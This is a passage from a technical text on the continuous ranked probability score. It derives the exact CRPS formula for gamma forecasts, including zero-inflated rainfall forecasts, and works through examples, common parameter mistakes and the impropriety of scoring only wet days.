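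They are also right that the CRPS depends on units, which makes it unsuitable for averaging over quantities as different as lengths and concentrations. But they overstate the effect, since changing from metres to centimetres multiplies the CRPS by 100, not by the 10,000 they give.

They remove the units by replacing the outcome y with its PIT, v = F(y), and scoring v against a uniform forecast. The resulting score, ⅓ − v + v², is symmetric around one half. Twenty outcomes at v = 0.4 therefore get the same total as ten at 0.4 and ten at 0.6, although the first set suggests a forecast that is consistently too high. They base their statement that the CRPS is "insensitive to location bias" on this symmetry, but it is a property of the transformed score, which they acknowledge in a note is not proper.

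In the exponential example with a true mean of 1, a forecast with mean m has an expected transformed score of ⅓ − m/((m + 1)(m + 2)). This is 1/6 for both the true forecast and one that doubles the mean, and a forecast with mean 1.41 does better than either. By contrast, the ordinary CRPS gives the doubled mean a regret of 0.167 mm. More generally, shifting a correct forecast up or down by any fixed amount makes F differ from Q, so the regret is positive. Leutbecher and Haiden of ECMWF explain differences in the CRPS in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill* with an approximation that uses both the mean and the variance of the forecast error, so bias enters directly.

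Part of the objection also applies to the ordinary score. If the forecast is always uniform between 0 and 1, outcomes that are always 0.4 and outcomes that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 both give a mean CRPS of 0.093. This is all regret in the first case, but 0.05 uncertainty and 0.043 regret in the second. The mean score therefore does not distinguish a steady bias from scatter of the same size, and telling them apart requires the decomposition or the PIT histogram. For a skewed forecast, the scores differ slightly. With an exponential forecast of mean 1, an outcome at the 40% quantile scores 0.211 and one at the 60% quantile scores 0.216.

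Nane and Cooke's data show that the transformed score's blind spot matters for real experts. They used 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies, and tested each expert's accuracy with both the transformed score and Cooke's older method, which counts how many outcomes fall between the expert's stated quantiles. The transformed score was more lenient, with an average log accuracy score of −2.76, compared with −3.47 for the older method. Most of this difference disappeared among the 70 experts whose medians were too high exactly as often as too low, for whom the averages were −2.50 and −2.68.

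## Why the gamma distribution has an exact formula

The definition of the CRPS is an integral over all thresholds, and for many forecasts a computer has to approximate it by adding up thin slices. A gamma forecast has an exact formula instead. Let G be the gamma distribution function with shape α and rate β, and let H be the one with shape α + 1 and the same rate. Then, for any outcome y ≥ 0,

CRPS(G, y) = y(2G(y) − 1) − (α/β)(2H(y) − 1) − 1/(β B(½, α)),

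where B is the beta function, B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). Statistical software supplies all of these functions, so the formula is a closed form.

Scheuerer and Möller (2015), in *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting on a Grid*, derived the exact formula so they could fit gamma forecasts by searching for the parameters with the lowest average CRPS. This search computes the score many times, so it is slow if each computation needs a numerical integral. Their proof starts from the form with two draws, E|X − y| − ½E|X − X'|, and works out each term separately.

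### The average distance to the outcome

The first term depends on a special property of the gamma density. Multiplying it by the amount t gives another gamma density, apart from a constant. With g for the density of G and h for the density of H,

t g(t) = β^α t^α e^(−βt) / Γ(α) = (α/β) h(t).

The second equality holds because h(t) = β^(α+1) t^α e^(−βt) / Γ(α + 1) and Γ(α + 1) = αΓ(α). An integral of t g(t), which would normally need a separate calculation, is therefore the mean α/β times a value of H.

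Now split the average distance at the outcome:

E|X − y| = ∫₀^y (y − t) g(t) dt + ∫_y^∞ (t − y) g(t) dt.

The first integral is yG(y) − (α/β)H(y), and the second is (α/β)(1 − H(y)) − y(1 − G(y)). Adding them gives

E|X − y| = y(2G(y) − 1) − (α/β)(2H(y) − 1).

The product (α/β)H(y) is the *partial mean*, the part of the mean that comes from amounts up to y. For y > 0, H(y) is smaller than G(y) because amounts up to y are, on average, smaller than the overall mean. For a gamma distribution with shape 2, amounts below the mean have 59% of the probability but contribute only 32% of the mean.

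### The mean difference

The second term, half of E|X − X'|, doesn't depend on the outcome. Scheuerer and Möller took its formula from economics. Salem and Mount (1974), in *A Convenient Descriptive Model of Income Distribution*, had approximated personal incomes by a gamma distribution, with one parameter indicating scale and the other inequality. In 1979, McDonald and Jensen gave the gamma distribution's *Gini coefficient*, a common measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything.

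The Gini coefficient is the mean difference divided by twice the mean. As *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) sets out, it does not change if every income is multiplied by the same number. For a gamma distribution it therefore cannot depend on the rate. McDonald and Jensen's result is

Gini = Γ(α + ½) / (√π Γ(α + 1)).

Shih (2025), in *Expectations of some ratio-type estimators under the gamma distribution*, gives a short proof. Let R = X/(X + X') be the first draw's share of the total. Then

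|X − X'| = (X + X') |2R − 1|.

For two independent draws from the same gamma distribution, the total is independent of R, the first draw's share of it. Lukacs proved in 1955 that two independent positive quantities have this property only if both have gamma distributions with the same rate. The absolute difference between the draws is the total times |2R − 1|, so its average is the average total, 2α/β, times E|2R − 1|. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference divided by twice the mean, which is also 2α/β, so it equals E|2R − 1|.

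The share R has a beta distribution with both parameters equal to α, which is symmetric around one half. Hence

E|2R − 1| = (2/B(α, α)) ∫ (2r − 1) r^(α−1) (1 − r)^(α−1) dr,

with r running from ½ to 1. Substituting u = (2r − 1)² turns r(1 − r) into (1 − u)/4 and (2r − 1) dr into du/4. The integral that remains, of (1 − u)^(α−1) from 0 to 1, is 1/α. This gives

E|2R − 1| = 2^(1−2α) / (α B(α, α)),

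and the duplication formula for the gamma function, Γ(α)Γ(α + ½) = 2^(1−2α) √π Γ(2α), converts it into McDonald and Jensen's expression.

Half the mean difference is the mean times the Gini coefficient. Since Γ(½) = √π,

½E|X − X'| = (α/β) Γ(α + ½) / (√π Γ(α + 1)) = Γ(α + ½) / (β √π Γ(α)) = 1/(β B(½, α)).

Subtracting this from the average distance completes the proof.

If α is a whole number, the Gini coefficient is also the probability of getting equal numbers of heads and tails in 2α tosses of a fair coin. For α = 2 this is 6/16, or 0.375. The table gives half the mean difference as a fraction of the mean and of the standard deviation for more values of α.

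| Shape α | Fraction of the mean (Gini coefficient) | Fraction of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.637 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.530 |
| 4 | 0.273 | 0.547 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.557 |

The expected CRPS of a correct forecast is half its mean difference, so the middle column also gives the unavoidable score per unit of mean. A forecaster who always issues the true distribution, with shape 2 and a mean of 4 mm, will average a CRPS of 1.5 mm. The last column approaches 1/√π, or 0.564, the value for a normal distribution.

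Because share and total are independent, the standard estimate of the Gini coefficient, with n − 1 in the denominator, is unbiased for gamma data. The estimate divides one estimate by another, which usually causes bias. Baydil and colleagues proved the gamma result in 2025, and Shih's argument recovers it in a few lines. *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025) shows that the estimate is biased if the population is a mixture of different gamma distributions.

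### Equivalent versions

Scheuerer and Möller print the last term of the formula as (α/(βπ)) B(α + ½, ½). Written out, this is

(α/(βπ)) · Γ(α + ½) √π / Γ(α + 1) = Γ(α + ½) / (β √π Γ(α)),

which is 1/(β B(½, α)) again. Jordan and colleagues and the documentation of scoringrules use the shorter version. In either version, a program should compute the beta function from logarithms of gamma functions, because Γ(α) itself is too large for ordinary double-precision arithmetic once α exceeds about 171.

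It is also possible to remove H. Integration by parts gives H(y) = G(y) − (y/α) g(y), and substituting this into the formula gives

CRPS(G, y) = (y − α/β)(2G(y) − 1) + (2y/β) g(y) − 1/(β B(½, α)).

This version needs only one incomplete gamma function and is easy to compare with the formula for the normal distribution, which has the same structure.

For α = 1 the gamma distribution is exponential, with G(y) = 1 − e^(−βy) and H(y) = 1 − (1 + βy)e^(−βy). B(½, 1) is 2, so the last term is 1/(2β). The terms in y e^(−βy) cancel, and

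CRPS(G, y) = y + (2/β) e^(−βy) − 3/(2β).

With β = 1 this is the exponential formula derived earlier from the area under F.

Differentiating the formula with respect to y provides another check. The slope of y(2G(y) − 1) is 2G(y) − 1 + 2y g(y), and the slope of −(α/β)(2H(y) − 1) is −2(α/β)h(y), which equals −2y g(y). The density terms cancel and leave 2G(y) − 1, which is the slope of the CRPS for any forecast whose CDF has no jumps.

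### A worked example

Take a gamma forecast with shape 2 and rate 0.5 per millimetre. Its mean is 2/0.5 = 4 mm, its variance is 2/0.25 = 8, and its standard deviation is about 2.83 mm. The two distribution functions are

G(y) = 1 − (1 + y/2) e^(−y/2) and H(y) = 1 − (1 + y/2 + y²/8) e^(−y/2).

For the last term, B(½, 2) = Γ(½)Γ(2)/Γ(5/2) = 4/3, so 1/(β B(½, α)) = 1/(0.5 × 4/3) = 1.5. The table shows the calculation for three outcomes.

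| Quantity | y = 0 | y = 4 | y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(y) | 0 | 0.5940 | 0.9596 |
| H(y) | 0 | 0.3233 | 0.8753 |
| y(2G(y) − 1) | 0 | 0.7520 | 9.1914 |
| −(α/β)(2H(y) − 1) | 4 | 1.4134 | −3.0028 |
| Average distance, E\|X − y\| | 4 | 2.1654 | 6.1887 |
| Half the mean difference | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| CRPS (mm) | 2.5 | 0.665 | 4.689 |

Integrating (1 − G)² confirms the score at zero, since ∫₀^∞ (1 + x/2)² e^(−x) dx = 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5. The score at zero for any gamma forecast is its mean times one minus its Gini coefficient, which here is 4 × 0.625 = 2.5.

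For this forecast, all the terms combine into

CRPS(G, y) = y − 5.5 + (2y + 8) e^(−y/2).

The exponential term soon becomes negligible as y increases, and the score is then y − 5.5, which is the distance from y to the mean minus half the mean difference.

### Rate or scale

The most common mistake with this formula is to confuse the rate β with the *scale* θ = 1/β. Both are in wide use. Econometricians tend to write the gamma distribution with a scale and Bayesian statisticians with a rate. With a scale, the formula is

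CRPS(G, y) = y(2G(y) − 1) − αθ(2H(y) − 1) − θ/B(½, α).

If someone mistakes the rate of 0.5 in the worked example for a scale, the forecast has a mean of 1 mm instead of 4 mm. It then scores 2.63 instead of 0.665 when the outcome is 4 mm, and 0.625 instead of 2.5 when the outcome is zero. Because the wrong forecast scores better on the dry day, a low average score over a dry month would not reveal the mistake.

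Mistakes in only part of the formula are harder to find. Suppose a program evaluates G and H correctly but uses the scale, 2, in place of β in the two fractions. At y = 4 it returns 0.730 instead of 0.665, which is close enough to look right. At y = 0 it returns 0.625 instead of 2.5. Checking that the score at zero equals the mean times one minus the Gini coefficient is therefore more revealing than checking a score near the middle of the distribution.

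The Python package scoringrules accepts either a rate or a scale and raises an error if a user supplies both or neither, but it treats an unnamed third argument as the rate. The example in its documentation has an outcome of 0.2, a shape of 1.1 and a rate of 0.1, which gives a score of 5.50. A scale of 0.1 would give 0.07, so a user who supplies a scale without naming it can get a score that is wrong by a factor of about eighty and see no error message. Scheuerer and Möller avoid this ambiguity by describing each forecast by its mean μ and variance σ², which give the shape α = μ²/σ² and the rate β = μ/σ².

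### Which other distributions have a formula

Only two steps of the proof used the gamma distribution, the partial mean and the mean difference. For any forecast with a finite mean μ, write M(y) for the partial mean up to y. Splitting the average distance at y as before gives

CRPS(F, y) = y(2F(y) − 1) + μ − 2M(y) − ½E|X − X'|.

The CRPS of a forecast therefore has a closed form whenever F, its partial mean and its mean difference all have one. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) gives the same condition for continuous distributions in terms of the average excess over y and the expectation of X F(X). The two versions agree because half the mean difference equals 2E[X F(X)] − μ.

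The normal distribution meets the condition easily. Its density satisfies (x − μ) f(x) = −σ² f'(x), so M(y) = μF(y) − σ² f(y). The difference between two independent draws is normal with variance 2σ², which makes the mean difference 2σ/√π. Hence

CRPS(F, y) = (y − μ)(2F(y) − 1) + 2σ² f(y) − σ/√π.

The gamma formula without H differs from this one only in the factor in front of the density and the constant at the end. The two factors are equal at the mean, y = α/β, where 2y/β = 2α/β², which is twice the variance.

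A log-normal quantity is one whose logarithm is normal, say with mean m and standard deviation s. Its density has the same useful property as the gamma density: multiplied by x, it becomes the mean times another log-normal density, in which m has increased by s². With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the partial mean is therefore μΦ((log y − m − s²)/s), where μ = e^(m + s²/2). The Gini coefficient is 2Φ(s/√2) − 1. Baran and Lerch give the resulting formula in *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2014):

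CRPS(F, y) = y(2F(y) − 1) − 2μ[Φ((log y − m − s²)/s) + Φ(s/√2) − 1].

With the same mean and variance as the worked example, the three distributions score much alike.

| Outcome (mm) | Gamma | Log-normal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 14.50 | 14.63 | 14.40 |

The normal forecast gives about 8% probability to negative rainfall, yet this barely affects its scores. Scheuerer and Möller likewise found only small differences between three families of distributions for wind speeds. A closed form thus makes the score easier to compute, but it is not evidence that the distribution suits the data.

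If the quantile function q(τ) is simpler than the density, we can integrate it instead. The partial mean is the integral of q(τ) from 0 to F(y), and E[X F(X)] is the integral of τ q(τ) from 0 to 1. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) gives the equivalent identities for the upper tail. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir use this method in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) for the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for amounts above a high threshold. Its quantiles are a power of 1 − τ plus a constant, so both integrals are elementary. The method would help little with the gamma distribution, which has no explicit quantile function.

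Taillardat and colleagues give the expected score of a correct generalised Pareto forecast that starts at zero as σ/((2 − ξ)(1 − ξ)), where σ is the scale and ξ, between 0 and 1, measures how heavy the tail is. This is half the mean difference. At ξ = 0 the distribution is exponential, and the formula correctly gives σ/2. As ξ approaches 1, the expected score grows without limit because the mean does too.

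### The generalised beta-prime family

A recent addition to the list shows how far the method reaches. LeDuc (2026), in *The Continuous Rank Probability Score of a Generalized Beta-Prime Distribution*, a working paper from March 2026, derives the score for a family with four parameters. It arises as the ratio of two variables of a generalised gamma type, and its uses include modelling incomes and, in remote sensing, ratios of light intensities. With shapes a and b, power k and scale c, the density is proportional to

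x^(ak−1) / (1 + (x/c)^k)^(a+b), for x > 0.

The family includes two distributions that economists use to model incomes, the Singh-Maddala (a = 1) and the Dagum (b = 1). When a and b are both 1, the distribution is log-logistic, the only one of the three with a known CRPS formula before LeDuc's paper. His results reduce to that formula in that case.

The Singh-Maddala case shows why some members are simpler than others. The probability of exceeding x is (1 + (x/c)^k)^(−b), and its square has the same form with 2b instead of b. The score at zero, which is the integral of this square, is therefore the mean of another Singh-Maddala distribution:

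CRPS(F, 0) = c Γ(1 + 1/k) Γ(2b − 1/k) / Γ(2b).

This is the constant term in LeDuc's formula. For a Dagum distribution, squaring F itself doubles a in the same way. Neither shortcut works for the general family, whose mean difference involves a *generalised hypergeometric function*. This function is an infinite series, and fewer software libraries include it than include the incomplete gamma function. The series converges only if bk > 1, which is also the condition for a finite mean. It converges slowly when bk is close to 1, so the general formula is less convenient than the one for the gamma distribution.

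LeDuc checked his formula against simulations with 40 million draws for 15 sets of parameters, and the largest relative difference was 0.19%. The three largest absolute differences occur where the distribution has infinite variance. Averages of random draws converge more slowly in such cases, so the simulation is a more likely source of these differences than the formula. One of the other cases, with a = 1, b = 2, k = 2, c = 1 and y = 1, can be worked out by hand. The average distance is exactly ½ and half the mean difference is 3π/32, so the score is 0.205476, which matches LeDuc's value to all six decimals.

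### Two scores for one gamma forecast

For the wet-day distribution from the rainfall example, with shape 2 and scale 1.5, the gamma formula gives exact values for the two curves that Jordan and colleagues plotted:

CRPS(G, y) = y − 4.125 + (2y + 6) e^(−y/1.5), and
logarithmic score = 0.811 − log y + y/1.5.

| Outcome (mm) | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 1.87 | 5.42 |
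| 0.1 | 1.78 | 3.18 |
| 1.5 (mode) | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| 2.52 (median) | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| 3 (mean) | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 5.91 | 5.18 |

The logarithmic score penalizes an outcome of 0.01 mm more than one of 10 mm, because the forecast density is slightly lower at 0.01 mm. But 0.01 mm is much closer to the bulk of the forecast, so the CRPS is about three times as large for 10 mm. Near zero, the logarithmic score is also very sensitive to measurement error. If a gauge shows 0.01 mm when 0.1 mm fell, the logarithmic score rises by 2.24 but the CRPS by only 0.09 mm.

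For large outcomes, both curves are nearly straight lines. The CRPS rises by almost 1 mm for each extra millimetre in the outcome, whatever the gamma forecast, while the slope of the logarithmic score approaches the rate β. The logarithmic score therefore penalises each extra millimetre less when the forecast has a small rate, and so a long tail.

At an outcome of exactly zero, the logarithmic score of a gamma forecast depends on whether the shape α is above, equal to or below 1. For α above 1, the density falls to zero there and the score is infinite, the worst possible value. For α = 1, the score is −log β. For α below 1, the density grows without limit near zero, so the score tends to minus infinity, the best possible value. A single dry day can therefore give a forecast with shape 1.01 the worst possible score and one with shape 0.99 the best, although the two distributions are almost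 identical. With a mean of 3 mm, their CRPS values at zero are 1.51 mm and 1.49 mm.

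## Adding a point mass at zero

The rainfall forecast in the opening example combined a probability p0 of no rain with a gamma distribution G for the amount if it does rain. With w = 1 − p0 for the chance of rain, the general form of such a forecast is

F(x) = p0 + wG(x) for x ≥ 0, and F(x) = 0 for x < 0.

This is the *zero-inflated gamma* distribution. Forecasters often estimate its two parts separately. Berrocal, Raftery and Gneiting (2008), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Field Forecasting Using a Two-Stage Spatial Model*, did this to correct the output of a numerical weather model for the Pacific Northwest. At each site, they used one regression to turn the model's prediction into a chance of rain, and another set of equations to turn it into the mean and variance of a gamma distribution for the cube root of the amount. The point mass can be small. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir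 and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, show a forecast of six-hour rainfall at Frankfurt with a probability of 0.033 at zero.

### The formula

The CRPS needs no special treatment for the point mass, because it depends on the forecast only through F, which may jump. The jump adds nothing to the score, because the CRPS integrates over thresholds and a single threshold has no width. The point mass affects the score by raising F at every threshold above zero. For example, the forecast probability of "2 mm or less" includes the chance of no rain.

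The form with two draws gives the score quickly. Let Z and Z' be independent draws from G, which has mean μ = α/β. A draw X from F is zero with probability p0 and otherwise a draw from G, so

E|X − y| = p0 y + w E|Z − y|.

Two draws from F are both zero with probability p0², and then they do not differ. With probability 2p0w exactly one of them is zero, and they differ by the other, which is μ on average. With probability w² both are positive. Hence

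½E|X − X'| = p0 w μ + ½w² E|Z − Z'|.

Now subtract the second line from the first. E|Z − y| is CRPS(G, y) plus half the mean difference of G, and μ minus half the mean difference of G is CRPS(G, 0). Collecting terms gives

CRPS(F, y) = p0 y + w CRPS(G, y) − p0 w CRPS(G, 0).

The first two terms are a weighted average of the scores of two simpler forecasts. One is certain that the day will be dry and scores y, its absolute error. The other is certain of rain and scores CRPS(G, y). The third term is a reduction for combining the two instead of betting on one of them. At y = 0 the formula simplifies to

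CRPS(F, 0) = w² CRPS(G, 0).

The third term is easy to leave out by mistake. Without it, the expected score is linear in p0, so the best report is always p0 = 0 or p0 = 1, whatever the forecaster believes.

The derivation used nothing about G except that its amounts are positive and have a finite mean. It therefore also covers Berrocal and colleagues' amounts, which are cubes of gamma variables, and *Observation Assimilation Transformer* (2026) has the same three terms with log-normal amounts. For gamma amounts, substituting the exact formula for CRPS(G, y) gives

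CRPS(F, y) = y(2F(y) − 1) − w(α/β)(2H(y) − w) − w²/(β B(½, α)),

where H is again the gamma distribution function with shape α + 1 and rate β. Setting p0 = 0 returns the formula without a point mass.

Jordan and colleagues publish a formula for an exponential forecast with a point mass, which provides a check. For a mean of 1 and an outcome y ≥ 0 it is, in the present notation,

CRPS(F, y) = y − 2wG(y) + w²/2.

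The exponential score without a point mass is y − 2G(y) + ½, and its value at zero is ½. The three-term formula therefore gives

p0 y + w(y − 2G(y) + ½) − ½p0 w = y − 2wG(y) + ½w(1 − p0),

and since 1 − p0 = w, the two agree. Jordan and colleagues' formulas for uniform and generalised Pareto forecasts with a point mass at the lower end pass the same test.

Their R package accepts a point mass for those three distributions but not for the gamma. *Continuous Ranked Probability Score*, the reference page of the Python package scoringrules, likewise lists a point mass for the exponential and the generalised Pareto but not for the gamma. Users of either package can still score a zero-inflated gamma exactly by calling the gamma CRPS function twice, once at the outcome and once at zero, and combining the results using the three-term formula.

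### The example with dry days

The gamma forecast in the previous section had shape 2, rate 0.5 per millimetre and a mean of 4 mm, and it scored 2.5 mm for an observation of zero. In this section it describes only the wet days, and the chance of a dry day is 0.4.

| Quantity (mm) | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 4 | y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0 y | 0 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| w CRPS(G, y) | 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 2.81 |
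| −p0 w CRPS(G, 0) | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| CRPS(F, y) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.40 | 6.21 |
| For comparison, CRPS(G, y) | 2.50 | 1.57 | 0.67 | 4.69 |

All the terms combine into

CRPS(F, y) = y − 3.9 + (1.2y + 4.8) e^(−y/2).

Adding the point mass improves the score from 2.50 to 0.90 if the day is dry and worsens it from 0.67 to 1.40 if 4 mm falls. It also improves the score if 1 mm falls, even though G alone gives rain a probability of 1, because the CRPS measures distance and 1 mm is closer to zero than to most of the amounts likely under G. For a fixed outcome the score is a parabola in p0, and for 1 mm its minimum is at p0 = 0.61. Some positive p0 improves the score unless more than about 3.1 mm falls.

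If the forecast is true, its expected score is half its mean difference, which is p0wμ + w² × 1.5 = 0.96 + 0.54 = 1.50 mm. The 0.96 mm comes from pairs of draws with one dry day and one wet day, so nearly two thirds of the unavoidable score is due to not knowing whether it will rain. The gamma forecast without dry days happens to have the same expected score. For a chance of rain w, the unavoidable score here is 4w − 2.5w², which peaks at 1.60 mm when w = 0.8 and falls towards zero as w approaches zero.

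### The cost of errors in the two parts

Suppose the true distribution Q has the same form, with probability q0 of zero. If the forecaster has the right amount distribution G but the wrong probability of zero, the gap F(x) − Q(x) is (p0 − q0)(1 − G(x)) at every threshold above zero. The regret is the integral of its square:

regret = (p0 − q0)² ∫₀^∞ (1 − G)² dx = (p0 − q0)² CRPS(G, 0).

The factor (p0 − q0)² is the regret of the Brier score for the event "no rain". Multiplying by CRPS(G, 0) converts it to millimetres and scales it by the typical wet-day amount. In the example, a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of a dry day when the true chance is 40% loses 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.10 mm per day on average. In a place where every wet-day amount is twice as large, the average loss from the same mistake is 0.20 mm per day.

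Now let the probability of zero be right and the amounts wrong, with G' in place of the true G. The gap is w(G'(x) − G(x)), so

regret = w² ∫₀^∞ (G' − G)² dx.

The integral is the penalty for the same error if it rained every day. In a place with rain on one day in ten, the penalty is a hundredth of that, even though the amounts matter on a tenth of days. This is because the score uses the squared error in the probability of exceeding each threshold, and these probabilities are all multiplied by w before the error is squared.

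The table gives the increase in expected CRPS from doubling every amount in the example by changing the rate from 0.5 to 0.25. For this change, the integral of (G' − G)² is 0.981 mm.

| Chance of rain, w | Unavoidable score (mm) | Regret from doubled amounts (mm) | Regret as a share of the unavoidable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.981 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.353 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.088 | 9% |
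| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.010 | 3% |

With w = 0.1, raising the forecast chance of rain from 10% to 20% while keeping the right amounts increases the expected CRPS by 0.025 mm, more than twice the increase from doubling all the amounts. Yet the doubled amounts could mislead someone who plans for heavy rain, because they raise the forecast probability of more than 10 mm from 0.4% to 2.9%, seven times the true value. The CRPS barely reflects this error because it squares the difference of 2.5 percentage points. An average score from a dry place is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the amount forecasts.

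When both parts are wrong, their costs do not simply add up. The regret is then

∫₀^∞ (w(1 − G') − (1 − q0)(1 − G))² dx,

and the two errors can partly cancel. Take the doubled amounts again, with a true chance of rain of 0.6. With the correct p0 of 0.4 the regret is 0.353 mm, but with p0 = 0.61 it is only 0.135 mm. Too high a chance of a dry day offsets the excess rain on wet days. So if someone compares several versions of a forecast whose amounts are too large, the version with the best CRPS can have the wrong probability of zero. This does not make the score improper, because the true distribution still scores better than all of them.

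### Scoring only the wet days

Dry days provide little information about amounts. Whether an analyst can legitimately drop them and average the score over the wet days depends on which distribution the analyst then scores.

Scoring the full forecast F on wet days is improper. Among the wet days, the true probability of zero is 0 and the amounts follow G. By the first regret formula, the expected score of a forecaster with the right G is

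½E|Z − Z'| + p0² CRPS(G, 0),

which is 1.5 + 2.5p0² in the example. It is lowest at p0 = 0, whatever the true chance of rain, so a forecaster who knows about the selection should always claim that rain is certain. Here are three forecasters with the same correct amounts, in a climate where 40% of days are dry.

| Forecast chance of a dry day | Expected CRPS, all days (mm) | Expected CRPS, wet days only (mm) |
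|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 (true) | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 0.8 | 1.90 | 3.10 |

The honest forecaster scores best over all days, and the other two tie because their errors are equally large. When only wet days are counted, the forecaster who never expects a dry day scores best, and this lead exactly equals that forecaster's deficit to the honest one over all days.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain the general problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*: selecting cases by their outcome makes a proper score improper. If an analyst multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster's best report is a density proportional to the weight times the true density, rather than the true density itself. Gneiting and Ranjan had proved this earlier. Dropping the dry days gives a dry day a weight of 0 and a wet day a weight of 1, so the best report is the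 distribution of amounts given rain, with no point mass.

For their own example, on extreme values, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from normal distributions with variance 2/3 and a mean that changed from case to case. One forecaster always issued the true distribution, and another, the "extremist", always shifted it upwards by 2.5. Over all cases, the mean CRPS was 0.46 for the perfect forecaster and 2.05 for the extremist. Over the cases with outcomes above 1.64, roughly the top 5%, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. They argue that people often make the same selection in public debate by judging forecasters only after a disaster, when always predicting disaster looks like skill.

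They also found that the reversal depends on how predictable the outcome is. When the mean explained most of the variation, the perfect forecaster scored better even on the selected cases. Predictability also reduces the problem for rainfall, but doesn't remove it. A skilled forecaster will usually have given a low p0 on the days that turn out wet, so the penalty p0² CRPS(G, 0) is small on those days. But the penalty is never negative, so a rival who forecasts the same amounts and always treats rain as certain still scores better on them.

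Selecting cases by the forecast does not cause this problem. For example, an analyst interested in rainy weather can keep all days for which a numerical model predicted rain a day ahead, but must also score those that turn out dry. Another proper option is to weight the thresholds in the integral instead of the outcomes.

Another shortcut is to remove the point mass from the forecast and score only G(x) = (F(x) − p0)/(1 − p0) on the wet days. This score is proper for the amounts. Both the forecast and the outcomes are conditional on rain, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true distribution of wet-day amounts. Lerch and colleagues describe a version of the logarithmic score, due to Diks and colleagues, that conditions the forecast in the same way, by dividing its density by the probability of the region of interest.

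But this score does not depend on p0. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of rain every day and another gives 99%, they will get identical scores as long as they agree about the amounts. A report that uses this score therefore needs a separate measure of how well the forecasts predict occurrence, and that measure should be proper.

### Zeros in a study of plant cover

A study from ecology shows how hard it can be to tell which of these scores someone has used. Tang, Frye and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-inflated Beta distribution regression modeling*, modelled the share of ground that two plant families cover in 180 plots in South Africa. One family was absent from 49% of the plots and the other from 31%. Their model has two sources of zeros, because a site may be unsuitable for the plants or they may be missing by chance. They compared it with two simpler models that each have only one source.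 They used the beta distribution for positive cover because it takes values between 0 and 1, but the same scoring questions arise for rainfall.

They define two scores. The first, which they call CRPS_f, uses all the data. For a positive outcome it is

p0² + ∫₀^∞ (F(x) − 1{x > y})² dx,

which is the CRPS plus an extra term p0². For a zero outcome they print (1 − p0)² plus the integral of (1 − F)² over the negative numbers. F is zero there, so this integral is infinite. Presumably they meant the integral over the positive numbers. With that correction, CRPS_f is the ordinary CRPS plus the Brier score for the event "zero".

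The corrected score is proper, because the sum of two proper scores is proper, but the extra term is unnecessary, since the CRPS already handles the jump. The extra term is also a pure number, whereas the CRPS has the units of the outcome. This doesn't matter for shares of ground, which have no units, but for rainfall, switching from millimetres to inches would change the relative weight of the two terms.

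Tang and colleagues compute the second score, CRPS_h, from only the positive observations. Their description suggests that they score the full predictive distribution on these observations, which would be improper and would favour models with too low a probability of zero. But when they explain in the supplement how they approximate the integral, they write F with only the parameters of the beta distribution and no p0. If they scored the beta part alone, CRPS_h is a proper score for positive cover and ignores the probability of zero. They do not make clear which of the two they computed.

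They pair CRPS_h with two measures of how well a model separates zeros from positive values. One is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher forecast chance of being positive than a randomly chosen zero. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every forecast chance would leave it unchanged. The other is Tjur's R², the average forecast chance among the positive cases minus the average among the zeros. It is linear in each forecast, so in large samples a modeller can raise it by replacing every chance above the overall frequency with 1 and every chance below it with 0. Neither measure shows whether cases given a 30% chance of being positive turn out positive 30% of the time. If CRPS_h scores only the beta part, none of the three measures rewards a modeller for reporting the p0 they actually believe.

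The consequences for their results are probably limited. In simulations where their own model generated the data, it had the lowest CRPS_h in all nine settings. With 80% zeros, most of them from unsuitable sites, it scored 0.086, against 0.151 and 0.191 for the other models. The treatment of zeros alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. When one of the simpler models generated the data, however, their model sometimes scored better than the true one. This could be chance, since they fitted each model to only 200 observations, but an improper score could also cause it.

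Tang and colleagues warn against using CRPS_f to compare models with different numbers of sources of zeros, arguing that the number of sources affects how concentrated the predictive distribution is. This caution seems misplaced for the corrected score, which depends only on F, so two models that issue the same distribution get the same score, however they explain the zeros. Tang and colleagues did use CRPS_f to choose among priors and to compare versions of their model with and without spatial effects. In simulations with spatial effects and more than 70% zeros, the version without spatial effects had the better CRPS_f, while the correct version did better on CRPS_h and on both measures of separation. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a spatial pattern from so few positive values, but it also shows that the choice of cases was enough to change which version ranked first.

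### A two-part score

The analyst who wants amounts to count for more can score occurrence and amount separately and add the results. A *two-part score* is

λ(p0 − 1{y = 0})² + 1{y > 0} CRPS(G, y).

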